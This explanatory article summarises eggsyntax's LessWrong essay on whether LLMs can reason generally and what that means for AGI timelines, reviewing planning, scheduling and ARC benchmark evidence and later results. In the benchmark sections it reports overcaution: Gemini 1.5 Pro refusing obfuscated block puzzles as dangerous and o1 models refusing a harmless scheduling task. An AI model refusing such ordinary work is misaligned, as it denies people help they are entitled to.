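# eggsyntax's "LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux": general reasoning in language models and AGI timelines

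## The question the post asks and the argument it makes

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* is an essay about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. A researcher who writes as eggsyntax posted it on 24 June 2024 to LessWrong, a discussion forum that many people in AI safety read. Eggsyntax argues that large language models may be incapable of fully general reasoning, and that if they are, forecasts of AGI within a few years lose much of their support. Eggsyntax does not claim to know whether the models have this limitation.

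A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a collection of writing that includes much of the internet. They then usually train it further to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were among the strongest LLMs in June 2024. AGI here means AI that does most cognitive tasks as well as most people, and a timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. On LessWrong, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question.

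### Two views of the same models

The essay starts from a disagreement that had become unusually visible that month. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, had just published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he forecast AI progress by extending trend lines. The computation used to train the largest models had roughly tripled each year, which is about half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computation, had contributed about as much again. Aschenbrenner added the two and called the sum "effective compute".

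He estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He loosely compared the change in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected two to three more orders of magnitude from larger computing clusters and one to three from better algorithms. His best guess for the total was about five, a factor of 100,000, which would produce a second jump in ability of roughly the same size by the end of 2027.

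Only part of his case rested on scaling, which means using more computation, data and parameters with the same basic method. The rest rested on what he called "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Early LLMs had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing they produced. He estimated that prompting them to write out the steps first, a technique called chain of thought, helped on such problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. He expected a larger gain of the same kind from models that could work for longer. GPT-4 could sustain a coherent train of thought for hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words), which he equated with a few minutes of human work, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. He wrote that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and catch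 their own errors over such lengths. With a computer to use and access to a company's internal documents, such a model would become what he called a drop-in remote worker.

Aschenbrenner himself defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he thought it "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He chose that job because automated researchers would speed up AI research, and might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He answered doubters by pointing to the field's record. When researchers released MATH, a test of high-school competition mathematics, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of it. Its creators wrote that further progress would probably need new algorithmic ideas from the wider field. Models reached 50% within about a year and had passed 90% by the time Aschenbrenner was writing. He granted that developers were running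 out of internet text to train on, and that this might stall progress.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that no amount of this would produce AGI. He explained why in *Francois Chollet* (2024), an hour-and-a-half podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel released on 11 June. The interview marked the launch of a $500,000 prize from Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop for the first team to solve 85% of ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet had designed so that memorising would not help.

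In Chollet's account, an LLM is an "interpolative memory" that training fills with a huge number of small solution templates. Given a problem, the model fetches the template that fits, puts in the new values and runs it. Chollet was willing to let people call this reasoning, but he thought LLMs could barely assemble a new program on the spot when no template fits. He gave the example of the Caesar cipher, which disguises a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said LLMs could manage a shift of three or five, because those are common on the internet, but failed at nine, although nine is no harder for anyone who understands the method.

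So Chollet thought scaling adds skill but not intelligence. He saw GPT-4 as having a wider range of skills than earlier models but "the same degree of generalization". In his view, a model can't be trained on everything in advance because there are infinitely many possible tasks and the world keeps changing. He regarded LLMs as an off-ramp on the path to AGI and put his hopes in program search. In this approach, a computer tries many small programs until one fits the examples, using neural networks to guide the search.

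He also conceded to Patel that LLMs generalise to some degree, because a model with a fixed number of parameters has to compress what it stores. He granted that people, too, spend much of their lives matching patterns, and that memory alone could automate a great many jobs as long as the work stayed the same. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to tasks truly novel relative to its training data.

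Both sides make concessions, so the gap between them is narrower than "scale is enough" against "scale is useless". Aschenbrenner never thought that bigger models would suffice without unhobbling. Patel reported that his optimistic friends in the field also expected to add some slow, deliberate mode of thought to scaled-up models, and that they considered this fairly easy. Chollet considered it the hard part and thought the field had almost nothing for it. Aschenbrenner and Chollet also defined AGI differently, so automating office work might meet one definition but not the other. Their views do conflict over AI research, which is full of problems nobody has met before. Aschenbrenner's fast feedback loop needs models that can do this research. In the introduction to *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a page that collects the 2024 essay and its sequels, eggsyntax says that how far LLMs can accelerate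 AI research depends substantially on whether they can reason in unfamiliar domains as people do.

Early on, eggsyntax set aside a blunter form of scepticism than Chollet's, the "stochastic parrot" view that LLMs reproduce the statistics of language and understand nothing. eggsyntax called this the "weakman" version of the sceptical case, meaning one that real people hold but that is far from the best available, and said it was obviously false by 2024. One reason given was that LLMs appear to build internal models of the world. In the comments, eggsyntax pointed to Othello-GPT, a network in which the researcher Neel Nanda had found a representation of the game board. Another reason was a failed prediction in a 2020 paper, *Climbing Towards NLU*, which reported that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that no pure language model could solve the problem.

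A more modest worry remained. In a comment under *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), the November follow-up, eggsyntax wrote that LLMs might be much less general than they seem at first. They have absorbed nearly all of human knowledge, and it is easy to forget how many worked examples that includes. Much of what looks like reasoning could be a simple extension of something in the training data.

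### What counts as general reasoning

The post's working definition of general reasoning is the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, and to apply that sort of thinking in novel situations. The literature is hard to search because other writers use different terms. "Planning" tends to mean the careful, stepwise part, and Chollet's "intelligence" mainly means the part about novelty. In a footnote, eggsyntax admits that the definition is incomplete and invites readers to substitute whatever reasoning the post's test problems require. A later attempt at a definition, in the comments on the November follow-up, listed deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation), performed with almost no avoidable errors, in any domain, and used to build a consistent internal model of the subject. Another commenter objected that people make plenty of errors and manage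 by noticing some of them, and eggsyntax agreed that parts of the list describe a scale more than a threshold.

Humans are not fully general reasoners either. Seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe has simple rules, yet hardly anyone could play it mentally without long training or software. For this reason, eggsyntax proposes that a system should have to make only the generalisations that are in-distribution for people, meaning close to what people have experience of. This standard is fair but hard to apply, because it sets how difficult the problems should be without helping an experimenter tell whether a given problem is new to the model. In the comments, eggsyntax conceded that nobody had a good way to establish that for a model trained on much of the internet.

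Eggsyntax asks what LLMs can do when they generate text normally, over many forward passes, rather than what they can do in one. A forward pass is a single run of the input through the network's fixed stack of layers, and it produces one token. It contains only so much computation, so there are problems that no model of a given size can solve in one pass. But each new token is added to the input for the next pass, so the model can use the text it has already written as scratch paper.

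The essay cites *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, a theoretical paper by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal about the transformer, the network design that LLMs use. If the number of intermediate steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. So the architecture does not rule out general reasoning. The theorem does not cover whether training on next-token prediction ever finds the right settings.

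### The chain of argument

The argument consists of three questions, each of which arises only if the answer to the previous one was unfavourable to LLMs.

1. Is the limitation real? In mid-2024 LLMs did badly at certain planning problems and visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. If the tests were at fault, there is no obstacle, and Aschenbrenner's extrapolation becomes much more plausible.
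2. If it is real, will scaling remove it? The essay adds a practical limit here: at least within the next couple of orders of magnitude. A cure that needed a million times more computation would be no help to anyone forecasting AGI for 2027. If the cure comes sooner than that, the trend lines still lead to an automated AI researcher, and progress after that point is likely to be very fast.
3. If scaling does not remove it, will scaffolding or tools get round it? Scaffolding is software around a model that calls it repeatedly and gives it goals, memory or a plan. Tools are programs that the model itself can call, such as a Python interpreter. A model that cannot plan might still hand the planning to a program that can. AGI could then arrive soon, though it might look different, with the careful thinking happening slowly and outside the model.

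If the limitation is real and neither scaling nor software overcomes it, getting from LLMs to dangerous AGI would take at least one significant breakthrough. The essay jokes that it is hard to picture an AI system carrying out a coup when it cannot schedule a meeting with copies of itself.

This last outcome gives no date. In the comments eggsyntax described the missing breakthrough as one "of unknown difficulty", which might take two years or thirty. What it removes is the licence to read a date off the existing curves, since those curves measure progress in a kind of system that would not get there. The structure also favours short timelines more than the essay's title might suggest. Long timelines need LLMs to fail at every step, while a single success anywhere is enough to keep the short ones alive. Someone who gave even odds at each of the three steps would put only one chance in eight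 on needing a breakthrough. (The figures are for illustration; eggsyntax's own probabilities attach to different events.)

### Why the answer mattered for safety

AI safety is a small field, and what it should work on depends on how soon AGI will arrive. In *Numberwang* (2025), written with Nicky Case, eggsyntax complained that disagreement over LLM reasoning leaves the field's limited resources spread across a range of timelines, and that this is much less of a problem for the companies scaling up the models. A research programme that needs ten years to mature is of little use if AGI arrives in three. Conversely, a hurried effort to secure today's LLMs may be largely wasted if AGI is built on a different technology.

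Even if the question were settled, people would still need to plan for more than one timeline. One commenter agreed that weak reasoning in LLMs should lengthen expected timelines, but thought the effect was too small and too uncertain to justify ignoring very short ones. The commenter also thought the field was already neglecting the possibility that scaled and scaffolded LLMs would quickly become competent agents.

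Another commenter suggested a second way that generality affects safety. Some proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, such as debate and iterated amplification, break a hard question into parts that a weaker judge can check. This skill looks closely related to planning, so the commenter argued that both the supervision methods and LLM-based AGI depend on whether LLMs have it, and that the methods would therefore work if LLMs led to AGI. This could fail if developers turned from LLMs back to reinforcement learning, or if breaking up problems worked well enough to amplify a system's abilities but didn't preserve its alignment.

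### What kind of text it is

Eggsyntax presents the essay as a brief introduction to a disagreement, with some evidence on each side, and says it is neither a thorough analysis nor a review of the already large literature. For a fuller treatment, it refers readers to a section of *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a long survey from April 2024. Eggsyntax's own verdict is "I genuinely don't know!", followed by a list of probabilities.

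The essay received 219 points on LessWrong. A commenter, Raemon, praised it for writing up a fairly straightforward point that he had been wondering about and had not seen anyone write down. Another commenter replied that they had been making this point for years and linked three of their own posts. Eggsyntax had searched beforehand but missed them, and blamed the lack of a shared vocabulary.

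## The evidence from planning, scheduling and visual puzzles

In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax gave three examples of problems that people seemed to find fairly easy but LLMs mostly failed: rearranging stacks of blocks, planning trips and meetings, and solving ARC puzzles. Commenters found faults in all three. Newer models have since solved most of the problems.

### Blocksworld

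Blocksworld is a classic puzzle in research on automated planning. A hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a blue block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. The solution takes four moves: unstack the blue block, put it on the table, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the blue one.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built a benchmark called PlanBench around puzzles like this. An early paper, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), described these puzzles as the type of task "that humans are generally quite good at". The standard test has 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps.

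A model might solve such problems by recalling similar ones, since its training text contains plenty about stacking blocks. The group therefore wrote an obfuscated version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and "block b is on block c" becomes "object b craves object c". The problem above now starts with b craving c, and the goal is for c to crave b. The solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, and overcome c from b. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because the logic is the same. A model that works from the stated rules should also handle both, but one that relies on remembered examples should do much worse without the familiar words.

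LLMs did much worse. The best of them solved about 60% of the plain problems, and none reached 5% on the obfuscated ones. Eggsyntax counted this near-total failure among the strongest evidence against general reasoning in LLMs.

The obfuscation also makes the problems awkward to read, as eggsyntax acknowledged in a footnote. "Feast object from another object" is bad English, and "pain object" is a strange way to state a fact. A model whose deepest knowledge is of how English works may fail because of the wording before it gets to the logic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pasted a long excerpt from the prompt into the comments to show how hard people would find it too. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer these problems and classed them as potentially dangerous content, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". More recent tests use blander substitutes. *When Planning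 Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, replaces "stack" with "act3".

Still, the wording can't explain the whole failure. When Kambhampati's group told GPT-4 what each strange word stood for and suggested translating the problem back into blocks, it solved only 10% of the problems.

The comparison with people was weaker than it looked. The group gave one of the 600 plain problems, picked at random, to 50 people recruited online, and 78% solved it. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the whole set. Greenblatt objected that one problem can't represent 600, and that testing five problems with ten people each would have been far more informative. He estimated GPT-4's success rate at perhaps half the human rate, with huge error bars. Another commenter thought that Kambhampati often made his tests unfair to LLMs, and cited a block puzzle he had given to the *New York Times* as an example of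 LLM failure. Claude 3 Opus solved it when the commenter reworded it more naturally, and again when eggsyntax tried the original wording.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such a model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran it on PlanBench within a week. (LRM, for "large reasoning model", is their name for the new type.)

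| Blocksworld test | Best earlier LLM | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Obfuscated, no worked example in the prompt | 0.8% | 52.8% |
| Obfuscated, one worked example | 4.3% | 41.6% |
| Obfuscated afresh with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
| Plain, 110 longer problems | not given | 23.6% |

In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, eggsyntax gave the previous best score on the plain version as 57.6%, but that was the best only with a worked example in the prompt. Without one, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B had reached 62.6%. The correction makes little difference because the important result was the jump from almost nothing to 52.8% on the obfuscated version.

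The "attack" and "succumb" wording had been public for some time, so it might have been in o1-preview's training data. The row with random strings gives the results of a new test, in which the researchers replaced every name with gibberish such as "wio5amhq7814n006" that no model could have been trained on. o1-preview's score fell to 37.3%, but earlier models had scored zero. Leaked test data might explain part of the fall, as might the unreadable names or the new prompt format that came with them. But leaked data can't explain how o1-preview solved 224 problems with newly invented names.

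Kambhampati's group called the improvement "quantum" but concluded that it was neither general nor robust, mainly for two reasons. The model scored poorly on longer problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. It also did poorly on a set of 100 problems with impossible goals. It correctly labelled 27 of these as impossible and gave a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. In one case, its output included the argument that a goal should count as met because it had been true along the way.

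The longer problems are the better argument. Blocksworld has a simple method that works at any size: put every block on the table, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. If a system had properly grasped this method, its accuracy should not collapse when the number of steps doubles. But a longer plan also leaves more room for error, and the researchers suspected that a cap on the length of o1-preview's reasoning lowered its scores. In the follow-up *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) connected the model to a program that checked each plan and reported the errors. Within seven rounds, the combined system solved 98.2% of the longer problems. So o1-preview could usually produce a correct long plan if something else caught its mistakes.

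Another complaint was o1-preview's cost, about $42 per hundred problems compared with under $2 for GPT-4. The planning program Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer, in a fraction of a second each. These differences matter to anyone who needs a planner, but much less to eggsyntax's question about general reasoning in language models.

Eggsyntax accused the researchers of moving the goalposts, with some justification. They had long described LLMs as "approximate retrievers", and when o1 did well they put it in a new category, "approximate reasoner", which left their verdict on LLMs unchanged. Whether o1 belongs in a separate category affects what to conclude about scaling. Either way, it was a transformer that wrote text, and it solved problems that the group had used to show the limits of such systems.

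Later models solved much of what remained. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on far harder problems than PlanBench's in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which now also covers models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and gave the models no tools. A separate program checked every plan. For comparison, they ran leading planning programs for up to 30 minutes per task.

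GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best planning program, which solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, GPT-4.1 dropped to zero and GPT-5 to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the obfuscated domains, including Blocksworld, from the structure of their rules, so it could have used what it had learned about them in training. It never recognised the other four. If its success depended on recall, obfuscation should have lowered its score more in the domains it didn't recognise. Instead, its total fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Corrêa and colleagues concluded that the ability can't be reduced to recalling familiar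 domains. They also found that names still help, since every model that could solve any of the tasks solved fewer overall without them.

Some newer results look worse. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested models on samples of 50 problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld unaided, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%. GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% over four PlanBench tasks, compared with 76.6% for GPT-5-mini, an older, smaller OpenAI model. The gap more likely comes from the settings, such as how much reasoning each model did before answering, than from the smaller model being better at planning. This is a reason not to read much into a single low score.

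### Trips and meetings

For scheduling, eggsyntax relied on *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind benchmark with three kinds of task. The prompt supplies all the information needed. One task is to find a meeting time. For example, Gerald and Melissa want the earliest half-hour on Monday when both are free. Gerald is busy from 10:30 to 11:00 and for parts of the afternoon, and Melissa is busy from 9:00 to 9:30, from 10:00 to 11:00 and from 12:30 to 16:00, so the answer is 9:30. The other tasks are to plan a trip through several cities using only direct flights, and to plan a day in San Francisco to meet as many friends as possible.

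No model reached 50% on any of the three tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest score on trip planning, at 34.8%, while GPT-4o scored 3.7%. On trips with ten cities, every model scored below 5%.

The top-rated comment on eggsyntax's post said the paper had "an insane amount of errors in it". One of the commenter's two examples was a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, which adds up to 16. The benchmark evidently counts a day of travel towards both cities, which makes the problem solvable, with Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The commenter had guessed this, but replied that people don't count days in a city that way. They added that someone who commuted daily between two cities could then count 28 days in a 14-day trip, although the benchmark's creators claimed that each problem had only one solution.

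The other example came from the San Francisco task. The official solution included a ten-minute journey from SOMA to Nob Hill, but the prompt gave no travel time between them. This is an error, because nobody could find that solution from the information given. The solution also left out one friend, Andrew, which may be legitimate, since the task is to meet as many friends as possible and some may not fit.

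Eggsyntax had assumed that the problems were sound. After the comment, eggsyntax edited the post to warn readers to treat the paper with scepticism, and in November said the scheduling evidence had weakened almost immediately.

The trip problems seem to have been badly explained more than broken. Another of them, reproduced in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026), describes an 18-day trip to six cities with stays that total 23 days. Each of the five flight days counts towards two cities, which accounts for the difference, and the problem has a valid solution. A model's reasoning on it begins by adding up the stays, noting that they exceed 18 days and considering whether some must overlap. Models in the original experiments could infer the rule from the five solved examples in their prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have scored only 2.7% on trips with a single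 example partly because the rule was harder to infer. If so, the low scores partly measured how well models guess an unstated convention.

The first reasoning models made uneven progress. Valmeekam and colleagues found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1-preview, solved 94% of the calendar problems. But o1-preview solved only 4% of the ten-city trip problems. Both models refused the San Francisco task and flagged it as a possible breach of OpenAI's terms.

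In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4% of the trip problems, 93.0% of the calendar problems and 84.4% of the San Francisco problems. Gemini is unlikely to have matched the official trip plans so often if many were wrong, unless it had memorised the answers, which have been public since 2024. GPT-5.4 again did strangely badly on trips, solving only 5.3%, but slightly beat Gemini on the San Francisco problems.

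Even without flaws, this benchmark would have been weaker evidence than Blocksworld. Kambhampati's group and La Malfa and colleagues both point out that these tasks involve satisfying a set of constraints. In actual planning, each action changes what is possible next, and the general problem is harder.

### The ARC puzzles

Each puzzle in Chollet's ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1) shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A single hidden rule, different for each puzzle, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple case, the first grids might contain green loops and the second grids the same loops with their insides filled in yellow. The solver then has to fill loops of other shapes in the new grid.

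GPT-4o solved 9% of the public evaluation set when asked directly for answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model either, solved 21%. In September 2024 o1-preview reached 21.2%, which eggsyntax took as further evidence of general reasoning. However, o1-preview's training gave it no clear advantage over the best ordinary LLM on this benchmark, though it had a large advantage on Blocksworld.

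Greenblatt had already got much better results from GPT-4o. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), he described having the model write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the hidden rule. His software ran the programs on the example pairs and used those that produced the correct outputs to answer the test grid. This method solved about half of the public evaluation puzzles and 72% of a sample from the easier training set.

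A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the intelligence came from Greenblatt rather than from GPT-4o. The essay's author, posting as Egg Syntax, replied that the method would then work equally well with a weaker model, and predicted that it would do much worse with one. That is a good test of whether the model contributes something, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was reasoning as a person would. Greenblatt said that his method works quite differently from the way people solve the puzzles, and that LLMs limited to a similar amount of reasoning did considerably worse than people.

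People also disagreed about how well humans do on the puzzles. Eggsyntax had called them "reasonably easy for smart humans". The commenter YafahEdelman objected that this rested on a claim that two people had solved them all, and thought the top AI score might be close to the human median. Another commenter found a study in which people averaged 84%, but it used a subset of the training puzzles, and Greenblatt noted that the public evaluation puzzles are often considerably harder. A model's 21% on the evaluation set therefore can't be compared directly with the 84%.

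The argument mattered less after December 2024, when Chollet announced on ARC Prize's website that OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, had scored 75.7% on a set of puzzles kept off the internet. It scored 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model partly on public ARC training puzzles. Six months earlier, Chollet had told Patel that he doubted an LLM would reach 80% within a year.

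He accepted that the result was important. He thought o3 could adapt to new tasks as no earlier GPT model could, which was the kind of evidence he had said would change his mind. He did not consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that it worked by searching through possible chains of thought, which would make it a form of the program search he had long recommended. Like Kambhampati, he did not change his verdict on the older models and treated the new model as something different.

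Chollet and colleagues then made a harder version of the test in the same grid format. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored 3% on it. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example pairs with small interactive environments that come without instructions, so the solver has to find out by trial what its actions do and what the goal is. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in the same results that Mowshowitz quoted. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, behind the 79% that he reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the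 New Bazooka* (2026). The standard setup is the one to use for comparing models, and both models left more than a fifth of that test unsolved.

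## Whether scaling or tools remove the limit, and whether timelines depend on it

Commenters disagreed about whether larger models or added software would overcome the LLM failures of mid-2024, assuming those failures were real. They also disagreed about how much longer AGI would take if neither worked. Several thought AGI could arrive just as soon even if LLMs never learned to reason generally.

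### Scaling

One hopeful explanation was that the models could already reason but made mistakes too often. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* takes this argument from Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers Patel had interviewed. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing a 15-step task is 0.95^15, or 46%. At 99% per step, the chance is 86%. The longest task the model finishes at least half the time grows from 13 steps at 95% accuracy to 68 at 99% and 692 at 99.9%. A modest gain in accuracy would therefore look like a new ability to plan, and scaling had produced such gains before.

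The calculation assumes that slips are independent and that the model never notices one. It also doesn't explain the result that worried eggsyntax most: scores fell from about 60% on plain Blocksworld problems to almost nothing on obfuscated ones, even though both need the same number of steps. If slips alone caused the drop, the strange names must have made each step far more error-prone, which would suggest that the models depended on the familiar words.

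One commenter doubted that scale reliably reduces errors, citing Flux1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters that often gave people more plastic-looking skin than much smaller, older models did. Eggsyntax replied that scale reliably lowers the loss, the prediction error that training aims to reduce, but that nobody trains a model directly for realistic skin. That is a fair answer about images, but the loss doesn't directly measure general reasoning either, and eggsyntax acknowledged that progress on general reasoning is also hard to measure.

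In theory, a transformer can solve more problems if it writes out intermediate steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows how the gain depends on the number of steps. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer that must answer immediately can't solve some simple problems, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. It gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and remembers which of a fixed set of states it is in. With polynomially many steps, it can solve every problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In October 2024 eggsyntax added a newer paper, *Autoregressive Large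 Language Models are Computationally Universal*, which showed that an LLM can simulate a formal system as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

These results show that suitable parameter settings exist. But training adjusts the parameters gradually to reduce prediction error, and it may settle on values that predict well without implementing the algorithm. A network trained on enough multiplication problems could memorize the common products and never learn long multiplication, even though it has the capacity for both.

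Eggsyntax ran into this difficulty in the comments. A paper on the chess program Leela found signs that its neural network looks several moves ahead, and eggsyntax took this as evidence that the network had learned to search. A chess player replied that a separate program does Leela's searching, so the network might only recognise familiar sequences of moves. Eggsyntax then withdrew the claim.

Another participant, Daniel Tan, suggested that LLMs reason generally only about problems they have "grokked". A network groks a problem when, late in training, it goes from memorising examples to learning the underlying rule. Eggsyntax thought this would limit general reasoning to small, simple and common problems, because grokking takes so much training, but added that grokking might be only one of several routes to general reasoning.

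### Scaffolding and tools

In 2023 many people expected AutoGPT and BabyAGI to turn LLMs into effective agents. These programs called a model in a loop, gave it a goal and stored its results. By mid-2024 they had proved disappointing, and eggsyntax thought the most likely reason was that LLMs had trouble with planning and novelty. Before this, eggsyntax had seen the models as clever but lacking goals and long-term memory. That view changed because the models still didn't do very well when developers supplied both.

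One commenter thought a year was too soon to judge, since hard software problems often take years. They also complained that people could call anything that eventually worked "scaffolding". Eggsyntax replied that the word did not cover a breakthrough that produced a better model.

Another commenter worried about mistaking the scaffold's abilities for the model's, and compared scaffolding to the Egyptian army in the 1973 war with Israel. In the commenter's admittedly simplified account, Egypt drilled its units in a detailed script so that officers wouldn't have to make complex decisions in the field. The army fought as if it had more capable officers until the script ran out, and then Israeli counterattacks exposed the weakness. A scaffold can likewise take over the part of a job that the model can't do. If a task consists of A and B, and the model can only do A, a designer can select cases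 where B is easy, try many times and pass the failures to people, which may produce something worth money even though the model still can't do B.

A third commenter asked what would follow if the scaffolded system could do tasks drawn at random from all human mental work, and pointed out that people also rely on general-purpose aids, such as text editors and, in a sense, eyes. Eggsyntax agreed that success with a task-specific script would be poor evidence of general reasoning, and said the post was mainly about general-purpose scaffolding. This weakens one of the post's own examples, Greenblatt's ARC method, which used a general tool (a Python interpreter) in a procedure he had built for one kind of puzzle.

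Even good tools might be slow. An LLM in 2024 had to use many forward passes to write a request to a tool, then wait for the reply and read it. Eggsyntax compared this to a computer that keeps fetching data from disk because its working memory is full. The delay would matter little for novel research, where an answer is worth waiting for, but it would rule out constant use.

### Whether AGI must wait for general reasoning

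"LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux" claims that people's timelines should depend on whether LLMs can reason generally. One commenter objected that LLMs with poor reasoning might still automate the search for better algorithms and find the missing breakthrough themselves. Eggsyntax replied that LLMs' trouble with planning was some evidence, "although hardly conclusive", that they would be bad at this too. The commenter conceded that the idea needed evidence and wanted to design tests for it. Later events can't settle the point, because the models that now help with AI research are not the limited ones of 2024.

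Others argued that a missing ingredient makes the date of AGI less certain without making it later. One commenter, who thought LLMs "badly suck at reasoning", still expected real AGI within 1 to 15 years, partly because only one researcher has to find the secret. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that whatever approach replaces LLMs will need "frighteningly little training compute". If he is right, AGI could appear suddenly and without a giant data centre. A participant in the discussion of that essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost $30,000 in five years. But the same participant thought that cheap computation and growing investment should not by themselves raise the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%. So someone who based a short timeline on LLM trends would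 still have reason to lengthen it.

A related objection was that money and talent would soon supply whatever was missing. One commenter thought that timelines depend mainly on computation, and that a reasoning problem might add a couple of years. Eggsyntax replied that machine-learning researchers had called the transformer, from 2017, the last real breakthrough in architecture, so another of that size might be a long way off. Eggsyntax added that if LLMs stalled, investors might stop paying for the ever-larger clusters that were supposed to make new ideas cheap to test. The commenter put the chance of such a stall at 30%. Much of the disagreement was over what qualifies as a breakthrough. The commenter argued that two other advances since 2017 should count: training on human feedback, and "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a network for each token.

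The last objection is that AI doesn't need full generality to outperform people, because people don't have it either. A commenter on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* cited psychology experiments such as the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule and usually choose wrongly. The commenter added that much of what passes for reasoning is memory of conclusions that once took many attempts to reach. Eggsyntax agreed that people are limited reasoners and often don't reason at all, but was less sure that scaffolding would bring LLMs to human level.

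This objection is strongest for ordinary jobs. If a model handled 99 of every 100 problems and handed the last to a person, that person could in principle oversee a hundred times as much work. In research, though, the one problem the model can't handle may take most of the time.

### What kind of advance o1 was

OpenAI released o1-preview less than three months after eggsyntax's post, and the model doesn't fit neatly into any of the post's branches. OpenAI said little about how it trained the model. Eggsyntax reported a general belief that the training built on OpenAI's 2023 work on "process supervision", which rewards a model for correct steps as well as correct answers. One commenter thought o1 was about as intelligent as the GPT-4-class model underneath it, and only better at arranging that intelligence into long, relevant chains of thought. Eggsyntax thought o1 might have had enough extra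 training to count as a different model.

By the post's standards this was neither scaling, since the main change was to the method, nor scaffolding, since eggsyntax had excluded better models from that category. In a footnote, eggsyntax had dismissed training on human feedback as unlikely to fix reasoning and called other improvements after the initial training "too vague to really evaluate". One commenter came closer to anticipating this by asking whether LLMs might become superhuman at mathematics by practising against a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

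"Unhobbling" fits better because o1 achieved much of what Aschenbrenner had hoped to get from reinforcement learning. On this reading, the model already had the ability and OpenAI found a way to bring it out.

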